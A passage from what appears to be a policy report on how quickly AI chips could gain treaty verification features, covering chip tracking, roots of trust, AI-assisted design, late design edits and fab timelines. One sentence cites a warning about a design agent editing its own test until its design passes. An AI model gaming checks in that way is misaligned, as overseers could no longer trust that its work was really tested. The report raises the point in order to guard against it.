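The most useful part of the service for a treaty may be its monitoring of power use and chip utilization across whole data centers, which Nvidia built for efficiency. Inspectors could compare those figures with the work an operator declares. They would need another source to confirm the figures, which also pass through the customer's server.

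### Does the industry think it can be done?

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the magazine's November 12 article.

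Foster is the only source for this account, and he has a bill to promote. He acknowledges that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. The private remark may also mean less than it appears to, because the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip. Nvidia could truthfully say it can comply with such a law while doubting that location signals would work against a determined smuggler.

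Other evidence supports Foster's basic point. When he first described his plans in 2025, independent technical experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used something similar to track its AI chips across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100 chips.

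The trade associations have replied that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund fairly objects that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia's decision of November 30 further weakens the associations' case, because the company will now be running a location system at many overseas customers. It is hard to defend calling a check against commercial smuggling infeasible. But a treaty would need a check that holds against a government, and that is still untested.

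Foster's next bill, planned for 2027, would go beyond location by requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Congress passed it, chip companies would have to build much of the licensing system described above to comply with domestic law, and a later treaty could use it.

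### What an update can't add

Reusing existing hardware removes the need for new circuits, masks, wafers and packaging. It also avoids the 2.7 to 3.9 years that Petrie and Aarne allow for older chips to drop out of frontier work, since those chips get the feature too. A crash program would still have to write the firmware, test it and get it installed.

Some security features have to be in the chip from the start, and the clearest case is the signing key that the manufacturer embeds. Firmware could later generate a key on a chip that lacks one, but a verifier could not tell whether that key belonged to a genuine chip or to a computer imitating one.

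Current chips also lack physical protection. Petrie and Aarne caution that the chips' secure boot and attestation can't be relied on against sophisticated owners with unrestricted physical access. They therefore think workload records signed by current hardware may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. They would use such records between states as a stopgap, alongside tamper-evident seals, separate sensors and intelligence work.

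Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the hardware. The security experts they interviewed often recommended a hardware security module, a region of the chip that handles only security and is therefore simpler to protect. Leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack one; Nvidia's GPU System Processor handles security alongside other jobs. But one of the same experts remarked that the security community had managed to break every such module it had got hold of.

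Outside testing has also been limited. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies seldom hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and in 2025 Nvidia had no program that paid outsiders for finding flaws. A crash program could change this quickly because testing requires money and permission but no new chips, though it might show that the hardware is less secure than hoped.

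Manufacturers can repair only some of the flaws that testers find. They can correct much of the firmware after sale, but the first code that runs at startup usually sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. The circuits are also fixed, although updates to a processor's internal microcode can work around some circuit flaws. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the whole stock of 20.2 million would cost about $600 billion, and factories would need years to make the new chips.

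They expect that, without a major effort, verification built into AI chips will have unfixable flaws that let owners circumvent it. The risk is greatest for complicated mechanisms, which favors the location check over the workload record, even though only the record could prove the inference-only claim. They allow that existing chips may be secure enough, but only adversarial testing could show this.

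A rival state would also object that the update would come from a company under the other government's jurisdiction. The chips' owner would have reason to fear that it included a way to spy or to switch the chips off. Publishing the new verification code would help, but that code would still run on a processor whose design is secret.

### Finished designs for the next chip

Open-source roots of trust could remove some of that secrecy from future chips, because anyone may read the designs and look for flaws. The two best known are OpenTitan, which Google started with the nonprofit engineering company lowRISC and other partners, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022. OpenTitan's first product is a separate security chip. Caliptra, whose first full version came out in 2024, is the more natural fit for an AI chip because it is a block that designers place inside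 a larger processor.

OpenTitan has the longer history, and its dates give a rough idea of how long a trustworthy root of trust takes from scratch.

| Milestone | Date | Time since announcement | Would a new program repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | November 2019 | – | No |
| Logic of the first test chip frozen | June 2023 | 3 years 7 months | Mostly not |
| First chip declared commercially available | February 2024 | 4 years 3 months | Yes, inside the AI chip |
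| Production manufacturing under way | February 2025 | 5 years 3 months | Yes, inside the AI chip |

A program that began today could skip most of the first three years and seven months, because engineers have already tested the logic in silicon. Turning the logic into a physical chip, testing samples and preparing for production took the remaining 20 months. An AI chip has to go through those stages anyway, so including the security block might add little to the schedule, though the block could not be ready before the rest of the chip.

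This is only one project, and nobody ran it as an emergency. Its partners also had to work out how competing companies could develop a security chip in the open, which a later program wouldn't need to do again. The five years are therefore a poor forecast for a crash program, but they are still evidence against any plan to design a new root of trust from scratch in one year.

Copying a finished security design doesn't carry over all the testing that went into it. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, notes that OpenTitan documents its development stages and checking practices, and that record should help the next team. But Wang adds that a property checked in one configuration of a design doesn't automatically hold in another, and that a small change can have large physical effects. The connections between the security block and the rest of the AI chip deserve the closest checking,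 because even a sound block protects very little if another part of the chip can start up without it.

An open root of trust would also be only a foundation, because someone would still have to design the circuits or code that count operations and tell training from inference. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted open designs that also cover confidential computing and tamper-proofing. They list getting such designs into leading AI chips as a separate challenge.

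Even then, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips in use match the published design, and Baker and colleagues consider this an unsolved research problem.

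## How far can money, people and AI tools shorten chip design?

Designing a new leading-edge chip normally takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, even for a company with hundreds of engineers. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) present these figures in *Design Conductor* as common knowledge in the industry. They work at Verkor, a startup that builds AI tools for chip design, so they have some reason to stress how slow design is without such tools.

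Checking the design for errors takes the most time and money. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that checking takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Engineers check so much because they can't patch a finished circuit, and a mask set alone costs more than $30 million for TSMC's 2-nanometer process.

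Even so, first attempts rarely work well enough to sell. Siemens EDA found that only 5% of respondents who design custom chips reported success with their first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported in 2025 that the historical figure was around 30%. The 2026 figure is rough, since 5% of the survey's 320 custom-chip respondents is 16 people, and the organizers changed how they recruited participants in 2024. Siemens EDA also cautions against blaming any single cause. Still, a crash program should plan for at least one respin.

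### What more engineers can do

Once a specification defines how the parts of a chip connect, separate teams can write the logic for each part while others write the tests. Programmers can start writing the firmware on a simulated chip. Simulations can run on as many servers as the budget allows.

Other work has to wait for earlier steps. Engineers can't test the whole chip until its parts exist, and they learn exactly how long signals take to cross it only after laying out the wires. If a signal arrives too late, they may have to change the logic and redo part of the layout. Krishna and colleagues describe a late change of this kind as the most expensive and painful part of the process. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that such loops of routing, simulation and checking cause weeks of delay on large designs.

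Suppose ten engineers need a year to add an operation counter and a license check to a chip, and the government pays for ten more. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Task | Months with 10 engineers | Months with 20 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the specification | 2 | 2 |
| Write the logic and tests | 4 | 2 |
| Find and fix errors in the whole chip | 3 | 2 |
| Finish the layout and timing | 3 | 3 |
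| Total | 12 | 9 |

Doubling the team saves only a quarter of the time, because some tasks gain little from more people. A few architects write the specification, and for a treaty chip they may have to wait for two governments to agree on it. The last task depends mostly on how long the layout software takes to run. The actual saving would also be smaller than the table shows, because newcomers have to learn the design from people who are already busy. Going from ten engineers to twenty also raises the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 45 to 190.

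A government could instead pay several teams to build competing designs. Say each team is equally likely to need 12, 18 or 24 months. One team would take 18 months on average, while the fastest of three independent teams would take 14. Adding more teams can't bring the average below 12 months, so competition mainly protects against bad luck. At $400 million each, three designs would cost $1.2 billion, about 0.2% of the roughly $600 billion it would cost to replace the world's stock of AI chips.

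The protection is weaker if the teams make the same mistake. If three chips share one flawed root of trust, the same attack would work on all of them, so the sponsor should insist on different designs. It would also need enough specialists to staff every team and attack every design, and they may be harder to find than the money.

### What AI agents designed in 2026

An AI agent for chip design is a language model that works through a long task with the same software tools engineers use. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a startup's agent progressed from designing a simple processor to designing an accelerator for AI inference within about five months. Another startup, Architect Labs, announced an accelerator called Redwood in August 2026. All of these designs were small or incomplete compared with a data-center chip.

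| Design | Time | Size | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor's processor | 12 hours | 0.003 mm²; about as fast as a low-end laptop chip from 2011 | Memory caches; manufacture |
| Design Conductor 2.0's encryption block | About 48 hours | 0.11 mm² | Any request for protection against physical attack; manufacture |
| Design Conductor 2.0's accelerator | 80 hours | 5,129 arithmetic units; an estimated 5.7 mm² | All error handling; tests on long inputs; manufacture |
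| Architect Labs' Redwood | Under 2 weeks | Small enough to run on an FPGA | The specification, which two people wrote; manufacture |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so they can test a design on it without manufacturing a new chip. Nvidia's H100 covers about 814 mm², more than 140 times the estimated area of the 80-hour accelerator.

The omissions matter more for a security feature than for ordinary computing. Verkor's staff told the agent to leave out error handling, but people who attack chips often cause errors on purpose, such as by disturbing the power supply. For the encryption block, the staff asked only for speed. The agent tested the block on standard test cases and about 100,000 random inputs, which is good evidence that it encrypts correctly, but it could still leak its key through tiny changes in power use.

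The accelerator's test was short because Verkor had too few servers. Its agent could simulate the full system on a text of only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Krishna and colleagues wanted to try about 32,000. A crash program could fix this quickly by buying more computing power.

A less prominent experiment is closer to the work of adding a verification feature to a chip. The same agent added a function to an existing network switch in about four hours. The function adds up numbers arriving from several machines, an operation that large training runs use constantly. The engineers had to give the agent far more detailed instructions than they did for a design from scratch. They found that human review had become the main bottleneck for designs of every kind.

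The companies that make chip-design software now offer agents too. In June 2026, Cadence (2026) announced a fully autonomous version of its ChipStack agent, which writes logic, plans tests, runs simulations and tracks down errors. At Nvidia, the first customer, it cuts a typical five-week checking loop to less than a day. Cadence planned to give other early customers access in the second half of 2026. Its competitor Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an agent that produces checked logic up to 50 times faster. These savings shorten a project only when the rest of the team would otherwise be waiting for the checks.

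Most of the industry has not yet reorganized around these tools. Siemens EDA found that 82.8% of survey participants had gone beyond pilot projects in using AI to check designs, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated. AI agents still fail at many hard design tasks. The best agent scored 16.6% on a deliberately difficult test from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

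### The fastest real example

Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom, is the best guide to what a crash program could achieve. It went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. AI models helped engineers explore possible circuits and shortened their rounds of design and checking. Because Jalapeño is a full-size data-center chip with an unusually large compute die, it is much stronger evidence than the small designs in the table.

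Nine months may be too short to plan around, though. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from OpenAI's first hires for the team to tape-out. That is only slightly less than the usual 18 to 36 months, although OpenAI had to build its team from nothing. A government that recruits Nvidia's existing engineers could probably take closer to nine months, while one that sets up a new organization should expect closer to 16.

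SemiAnalysis reports that the work began in mid-2024, which puts tape-out in late 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the companies planned to start deployment in data centers in late 2026, roughly a year after the end of the record-breaking design stage.

Krishna and colleagues expect that teams using AI agents will eventually tape out even the most complex chips in three to six months. They sell such an agent, but agents' progress in 2026 makes their forecast more believable than it would have been a year earlier. For the design stage, a planner could treat six months as an optimistic case and nine to 16 months as the estimate the evidence now supports.

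### What stays slow when design is fast

If one stage of a project gets much faster, the others soon account for most of the time. Wang gives the standard formula. If writing the design takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

times faster. With *f* = 0.2 and *s* = 20, the answer is about 1.235. Even a tool that wrote the design instantly would make the project only 1.25 times faster.

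AI is speeding up checking as well as writing, so Wang also works through the example of a custom chip, from specification to fully tested device. The starting shares and speedups are hypothetical.

| Stage | Share of original time | Speedup, middle case | Speedup, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and logic | 15% | 4× | 8× |
| Checking and fixing errors | 35% | 2× | 4× |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25× | 1.75× |
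| Manufacture and assembly | 20% | 1.03× | 1.1× |
| Testing the finished chip | 10% | 1.2× | 1.5× |

After Wang adds 3% for managing the new process, the project takes 32% less time in the middle case and 50% less in the optimistic one. If AI did the first two stages instantly, the same shares of the schedule would leave half of the original time, so a three-year project would still take 18 months. The exact result depends on invented shares, but they are reasonable enough to show why making one task 50 times faster can't make the whole project 50 times faster.

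Fast agents can also create new queues if they propose more versions than the simulation servers or the engineers can examine. Wang also warns about an agent that edits its own test until its design passes, and about several agents that all miss the same errors. For a verification feature, people outside the design team should therefore control the acceptance tests. Independent testing takes time, but it may still bring the finish date forward. Suppose an extra month of checking lowers the chance of a six-month respin from 50% to 20%. That saves 1.8 months of respin time on average, so the chip is finished 0.8 months sooner on average, even with the extra month of checking.

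### Could a proof replace some of the testing?

Simulation covers only the cases somebody tries. A 128-bit code in a license has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and testing a billion a second would take around 10^22 years. A machine-checked proof can cover them all.

For the license check in an embedded off-switch, engineers would first write the main rule as a formula, such as "the essential logic is on only if the block has accepted a valid license for its current random number". Software would then prove that the rule holds when the chip starts, and that no single step can lead from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. Together, these proofs show that the rule holds for every possible sequence of inputs. If the rule is false, the software can often produce a sequence that breaks it, which engineers can use to find the mistake.

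This approach suits a small security block because the block has few parts and short rules. If AI agents wrote the formulas and proofs, checking the block's logic might take days or weeks. This is a guess based on the speed of the agents above, none of which built such a block. A proof would also help with a treaty, because Chinese and American engineers could each rerun it with software they trust, without having to trust whoever wrote it or the AI that helped.

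But the proof would apply only to the rule as written. Wang points out that a proof can't show whether the specification is complete, and some tools search only a limited number of steps, so their results don't rule out a later failure. The proof would also depend on the assumption that nobody can forge a license without the secret key. A second proof can show that the final circuit computes the same thing as the original logic, but it doesn't cover signal timing or whether power use reveals the key.

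A proof about one block also leaves its connections to the rest of the chip unchecked. Siemens EDA notes that the finished product can still fail when hardware, firmware and power behavior interact, even if every block is correct and all its formal properties have been proved. Proof is still worth including in a crash program, mainly because it could prevent a respin, but it would do little to shorten the mostly physical work that follows, which took OpenTitan 20 months.

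### How small is the present effort?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide worked on AI verification. The project in Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG roadmap would need 13 to 46 people for two to four years, so it alone could employ most of the field.

Funding is similarly small. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises and makes grants for large donors, invited proposals for hardware that could verify how AI chips are used, and planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million. It also considered a first grant of the same size for a new organization that would build working FlexHEGs within two to three years. At an assumed $250,000 per engineer per year, the roadmap's 52 to 92 person-years would cost $13 million to $23 million in labor alone, so the grant could start such an organization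 but probably couldn't pay for all the work.

In an essay for IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a public program of about $30 million over three years, which is less than the price of one 2-nanometer mask set. The program would produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and industry would then develop it into a product. They suggest either a DARPA-style program with several competing teams or a single focused organization. The single organization would explore fewer ideas but might move faster.

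Longview's upper figure is only 2.5% of the $400 million cost of one leading-edge chip design. A crash program could easily raise spending a hundredfold, but it would take longer to find a hundred times as many people who understand both chip security and what has to be proved under a treaty. Most of the engineers it needs already work for chip companies, so the quickest way to staff it is probably to borrow them and let the existing specialists write the requirements.

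No organization is currently responsible for making sure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. IFP recommends that government, AI companies and philanthropists form a consortium to set goals and deadlines and fund technical teams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would help lead it. The consortium would also coordinate a pilot data center where outsiders can verify the work. Separately, IFP wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to run their own research programs.

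The consortium's most immediate contribution would be hardware to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. Small research groups can't afford to break machines at those prices, which delays their work. Funding or donated machines from AI companies could remove this delay almost at once.

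IFP proposes two kinds of prize. The simpler one would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying what kind of work a chip is doing from its power readings. The larger one would be a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements about its use. Teams could win money by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This contest would take longer to organize but would be much more useful to a crash program, because it would expose weaknesses before a real treaty depends on the equipment.

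The Amodo and Lucid pilots are already under way on a smaller scale. Besides its network taps, Amodo is working on a way to rerun samples of a cluster's computations, power analysis, and methods for proving that a machine has wiped its memory. Lucid's installation is on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where the government-funded attackers control the test plan and will publish the results, including the failures. Neither pilot needs a new AI chip, so a crash program could expand both on its first day, while the chip designers were still agreeing on a specification.

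## Can a feature be added to a nearly finished chip?

When a crash program begins, chip companies will already have several AI chips close to tape-out or just past it. Adding a verification feature to one of those could save most of the nine to 16 months a new design takes. Engineers routinely make late edits through an engineering change order (ECO), a small, local change to a finished or nearly finished design. Siemens' *A cure for ECO headaches?* lists bugs, timing problems and functional changes as the usual reasons for an ECO, and describes the process as painful but better than a full respin.

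How much the engineers can change depends on which masks the company has already made and which of them it will replace.

| When the edit happens | What engineers can change | Masks to replace | What they must recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tape-out | Any circuit, if they can find room | None | The new logic, everything it connects to, and the layout and timing around it |
| After tape-out, keeping the transistor layers (metal-layer respin) | Only the wiring between existing transistors | Some of the wiring masks | The edited logic, the timing of every moved wire, and samples of the new chip |
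| After tape-out, redoing every layer (full respin) | Any circuit | The whole set | Nearly everything, including how many working chips each wafer yields |

### Before tape-out

Until tape-out, the chip exists only as computer files, so adding circuits takes engineering time but no new masks. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the proposal for thousands of small security blocks, is meant for chips at this stage or earlier. Chip designers regularly buy finished circuit blocks from other companies, and Petrie expects them to add the security blocks the same way. The blocks can go where signals arrive with time to spare, instead of on the busiest paths. For example, one could control a simple switch that sends data left or right.

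The blocks are hard to add late because they have to go nearly everywhere on the chip. Each one needs space beside the logic it controls and a connection to send out random numbers and receive licenses. If the space is already full, engineers have to move the neighboring circuits, which changes the length of their wires and therefore their timing. Petrie also wants auditors to check the physical layout to confirm that every data route passes through several blocks, because an owner could otherwise run forbidden work on the unguarded parts. Any later change to the layout could create an unguarded route, so the auditors would have to check it again.

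A company two months from tape-out may not want to delay a generation of chips to add the feature. It could send the original design to the factory on time and follow it with a modified version, which amounts to a planned full respin. The company would have to pay for a second set of masks, and the factory would produce chips without the feature until the modified version was ready. This is a real drawback for a treaty, but delaying the new chips would probably lead customers to buy more of the old ones, which also lack the feature.

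### Rewiring what is already there

A factory makes a chip's transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring above them. If the company keeps its transistor masks, the new chips will have the same transistors in the same places, and engineers can only change the wiring between them.

Designers prepare for late changes by scattering spare cells around the chip. A cell is a small group of transistors that does one simple job. For example, a logic gate combines a few signals into one, and a flip-flop stores one bit. A spare cell sits idle, with its inputs tied to a fixed value and its output connected to nothing (Kumar, Saxena et al., *Novel Spare Cell Architecture*). To correct a faulty gate, engineers disconnect it and wire in a nearby spare.

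A spare cell has to be close to the signal it will connect to. In *Reap What You Sow*, a 2008 study of where to put spare cells, Chang, Markov and Bertacco considered only gates within 40 micrometers of the signal, because longer wires would slow the circuit too much. The spare also has to be the right type, or engineers must combine several cells to do the work of one. In tests on processor designs, they found that a single gate could often reproduce an existing signal in control logic, which is largely made up of "if this, then that" decisions, but that this was much harder in circuits that do arithmetic. The result is mildly encouraging for verification features, since a rule like "run only if the license is valid" is control logic. Counting operations inside the arithmetic units would be harder to add.

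Some designers fill the gaps in a chip with cells that a wiring change can turn into working gates, and Synopsys sells libraries of them. According to an article on the industry site Design & Reuse, they are more flexible than ordinary spare cells because engineers can make any kind of cell they need from a single filler cell. The change may require one extra mask, for the contacts that join the transistors to the wires. But the filler cells have to be in the design before the company fixes the transistor layers. If a government thinks it may want verification features in a year or two, one of the cheaper ways to prepare would be to pay chip companies to include more of these cells now.

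Engineers can also try out an edit before ordering any masks. A focused ion beam is a tool that cuts and joins the wires on one chip at a time. It is far too slow for mass production, and it has trouble making long wires or reaching the lowest layers. It could still give hired attackers a few modified chips to work on early. This would be more difficult on the newest chips, since Petrie notes that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. (He counts this as an advantage, because it makes tampering harder too.)

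After rewiring, engineers have to check that the logic does what they intended, that nothing else changed, and that the timing still works. If a signal now arrives too early, they can delay it with a longer wire, but Design & Reuse warns that a long enough wire can degrade the signal. For a security feature, testers should also repeat any measurements of whether power use reveals a secret key, because moving wires changes a circuit's electrical behavior.

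### Would the embedded off-switch fit?

Petrie's security block is a useful test case because he gives its size, which he puts at under 40,000 transistors. At the usual four transistors per gate, that is equivalent to about 10,000 gates. The circuit that checks the signature on a license takes up about 9,000 of them.

Chang and colleagues wrote that spare cells could make up as much as 1% of a modern processor. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. If all of them belonged to four-transistor gates, and if Nvidia had left 1% spare, the supply would be

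80 billion ÷ 4 × 0.01 = 200 million spare gates.

One off-switch block would use 10,000 gates, or 0.005% of the 200 million available. Even 10,000 blocks would use 100 million gates, or half the supply, so the off-switch seems to fit.

The calculation is optimistic, though, because many of the H100's transistors store data and don't form gates. The 1% figure is also an upper value for processors made almost two decades ago, and Nvidia may leave far fewer spares. At 0.1%, 10,000 blocks would need five times the whole supply. Designers also include spares to fix bugs, so using half of them on a new feature would leave fewer to fix bugs in that feature.

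The distance between spare gates is a bigger problem. The H100 covers about 814 mm², and at its average gate density a purpose-built block of 10,000 gates would fit in a square 20 micrometers on a side. If only one gate in a hundred is spare, 10,000 spare gates would be spread over a hundred times the area, a square 200 micrometers on a side, and the wires between them would be about ten times as long. Within 40 micrometers of any given point there would be only about 1,200 spare gates, an eighth of what one block needs.

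Long wires might be tolerable in the signature check itself, which can run slowly because a block may need a new license only once or twice a day. But the wires have to fit through layers that are already crowded, and edits at thousands of places would probably change most of the wiring masks. The check also works with numbers hundreds of bits long, so each block needs hundreds of spare flip-flops as well as gates. Chang and colleagues warn that a large change in function, which uses many spare cells, can make a metal-layer fix difficult or even impossible.

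The result would also be less secure. Petrie wants the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that anyone who tampers with one risks breaking the other, but spare cells are wherever the designers happened to leave them. The scheme also needs many blocks, so that an attacker who wants to use the chip has to disable most of them without damaging it. Engineers might wire up a handful of blocks from spares, but that would lose most of the protection. The embedded off-switch therefore needs a full respin or a new chip.

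### What does fit in a metal-layer respin

Small changes to existing circuits are much more promising. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters that track arithmetic operations, traffic between chips and power use, and designers could add logic that compares their readings with a licensed maximum.

Suppose one of these counters has 64 bits and counts every operation. (The width is invented.) At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the counter would fill up and start again from zero after

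2^64 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 46,000 seconds,

or about 13 hours. Eight more bits would make it last 256 times as long, about 137 days, which is more than the 96-day training run in the earlier example. At roughly ten gates per bit, the wider counter would need about 80 spare gates. A circuit that stops the chip when the count reaches a limit might need a few hundred more. These are rough guesses, but they are well below the 1,200 gates within reach.

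The owner must not be able to set the count back. In Petrie's design, a block's allowance is zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a restart leaves the chip locked until a new license arrives. A metal-layer respin could copy this rule and cut the connection that lets ordinary firmware reset the counter. The processor already on the chip would still have to check the license in firmware, so the check would have all the weaknesses of current security hardware. Ansari compares three designs for counting operations and considers adapted counters the weakest against a determined adversary. Their main use, in Ansari's view, is in domestic regulation, where operators cooperate. A rewired counter would be somewhat better than an adapted one, but still not good enough for a treaty between rivals.

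Engineers can also use a metal-layer respin to alter an existing check, for example so that the chip will not start unless a certain security setting is on. They can connect a path that is present but unused, such as a signal from the security processor that can halt the arithmetic units. In some chips the wiring layers also determine the contents of the permanent startup code, so a respin could correct a flaw in that code on new chips, though no update can correct it on existing ones.

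Anything that needs thousands of new gates close together, such as a separate signature checker or a complete root of trust like Caliptra, requires a full respin. Adding parts that aren't made of ordinary gates, such as extra permanent memory for keys, also requires one unless the designers left some unused.

A chip company could avoid this limit by putting the complete feature into its next design and leaving it switched off. If governments later reached an agreement, a small wiring change or a firmware update could turn it on. The company would have to test the feature as thoroughly as if it were in use, and foreign customers would probably object to a dormant feature that could disable their chips. But the slow engineering could be done before the political decision, so a crash program would start with most of the work finished.

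### What the masks cost

A full respin requires a whole new set of masks, and masks have become more expensive with each generation of chips. Chang and colleagues put the price of a set at nearly $10 million in 2008, and Krishna and colleagues cite $30 million or more for 2-nanometer chips.

A metal-layer respin costs much less than a full respin. Eternal Learning's online tutorial *Metal ECO flow* estimates that a full respin may take around 100 masks, while a metal-only change usually takes two to four. Four average masks from a $30 million set of 100 would cost $1.2 million. A small edit would probably cost less than that, because wiring masks have larger features and are cheaper than transistor masks. A larger edit would change more layers and cost more.

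This cost difference matters to ordinary companies but shouldn't matter to a crash program, because a $30 million mask set spread over a million chips adds $30 to a product that sells for around $30,000. A metal-layer respin is attractive mainly because it is faster. If the factory has kept some unfinished wafers that already have their transistors, it can start from those. Even so, Chang and colleagues reported that such a respin took several weeks.

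### Two repairs

On January 31, 2011, Intel announced a flaw in the 6 Series, a support chip for its new PC processors. Some of the ports that connect disk drives could degrade over time. Computers with the chip had been on sale for three weeks. Intel stopped shipments and said it would deliver corrected chips from late February and return to full volume in April. It expected to lose about $300 million in revenue that quarter and to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements.

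The edit itself was very simple. Shimpi (2011), in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, reported after a call with an Intel vice president that the fault lay in a single transistor, which received too high a voltage. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer did anything useful, so Intel cut off its power by changing the metal wiring. Intel had already made the fix and begun manufacturing before the announcement, so the four weeks to first delivery don't include the time it took to find the cause and prepare the new masks.

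Nvidia's repair to Blackwell in 2024 took longer to reach customers. Nvidia had said the chip would ship in the second quarter, according to Reuters. In early August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that design flaws would delay the chip. On August 28, Nvidia told investors that it had shipped samples and changed the chip's mask to improve the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. In November, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024) described the change as complete and successful, with production shipments due to begin in the fiscal quarter ending in January 2025.

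Nvidia did not say in either statement what the repair cost. Its gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter when it changed the mask, a drop worth about $1 billion on revenue of $30.0 billion. The company attributed the drop mainly to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material and to a larger share of new products, so the flaw accounts for only part of it. Even that part was probably many times the cost of the masks.

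Both companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry, so their schedules are a fair guide to how fast a top chip company can correct and remake a chip, but not to how fast it can add a security function. Intel disconnected something it didn't need. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of Blackwell that "there were no functional changes necessary", Quartz reported. In each case the engineers already knew what the chip should do and had a full set of tests for it. A team adding a license check would first have to write the specification and the tests, and then find people to attack the result.

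The Intel case also shows how a late edit can go wrong. Shimpi reported that early versions of the chip did not have the flaw. Intel introduced it by mistake in a later revision, the only one it sold, and discovered it through long tests at high temperature and voltage after about 8 million chips had shipped. Intel could find this flaw by running the chips until their ports failed, but a mistake in a license check might cause no failure in normal use. The first person to notice it could be an owner looking for a way around the rule.

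## How fast can a wafer get through the factory?

After tape-out, a leading-edge chip normally spends about four months in the factory. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) told the US Department of Commerce that making a wafer takes 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2-nanometer chips. The wafer spends most of that time waiting for machines. A crash program can pay to skip much of the waiting, but only for a small number of wafers.

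### One layer at a time

A factory builds a chip as a stack of patterned layers. For a typical layer, machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine light through a mask, etch away the unwanted parts, then clean and inspect the wafer. Making the whole chip takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product. Each layer sits on the one below, so extra machines can't build several layers of the same wafer at once.

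Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, in sealed boxes that overhead vehicles carry between machines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* describes a theoretical factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month and has 50 lithography machines, which print the chip patterns. If its chips had 80 mask layers, the factory would print 4 million patterns a month, or 80,000 on each machine. Each lot therefore returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and each time it queues with lots at other stages of production.

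The industry's rule of thumb for cycle time is

cycle time = mask layers × days per layer.

Robert Leachman, who studies chip factories at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best ones take 0.8. A 28-nanometer chip has 40 to 50 layers. The article's forecast was 80 to 85 layers at 7 nanometers and perhaps 100 at 5 nanometers, but it predates factories' adoption of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV can print some patterns in one pass instead of several, and a manager at ASML, which makes the machines, expected it to save at least a month at 7 nanometers.

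Eighty layers is a reasonable round number for a current AI chip. At 1.5 days per layer, a wafer would take 120 days, which matches van Gerven's figure. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), up by a week because it was increasing 2-nanometer production. That number is only a rough check, because it covers old and new processes and includes materials and finished wafers, but it is compatible with a leading-edge cycle time of about four months.

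### Why wafers wait

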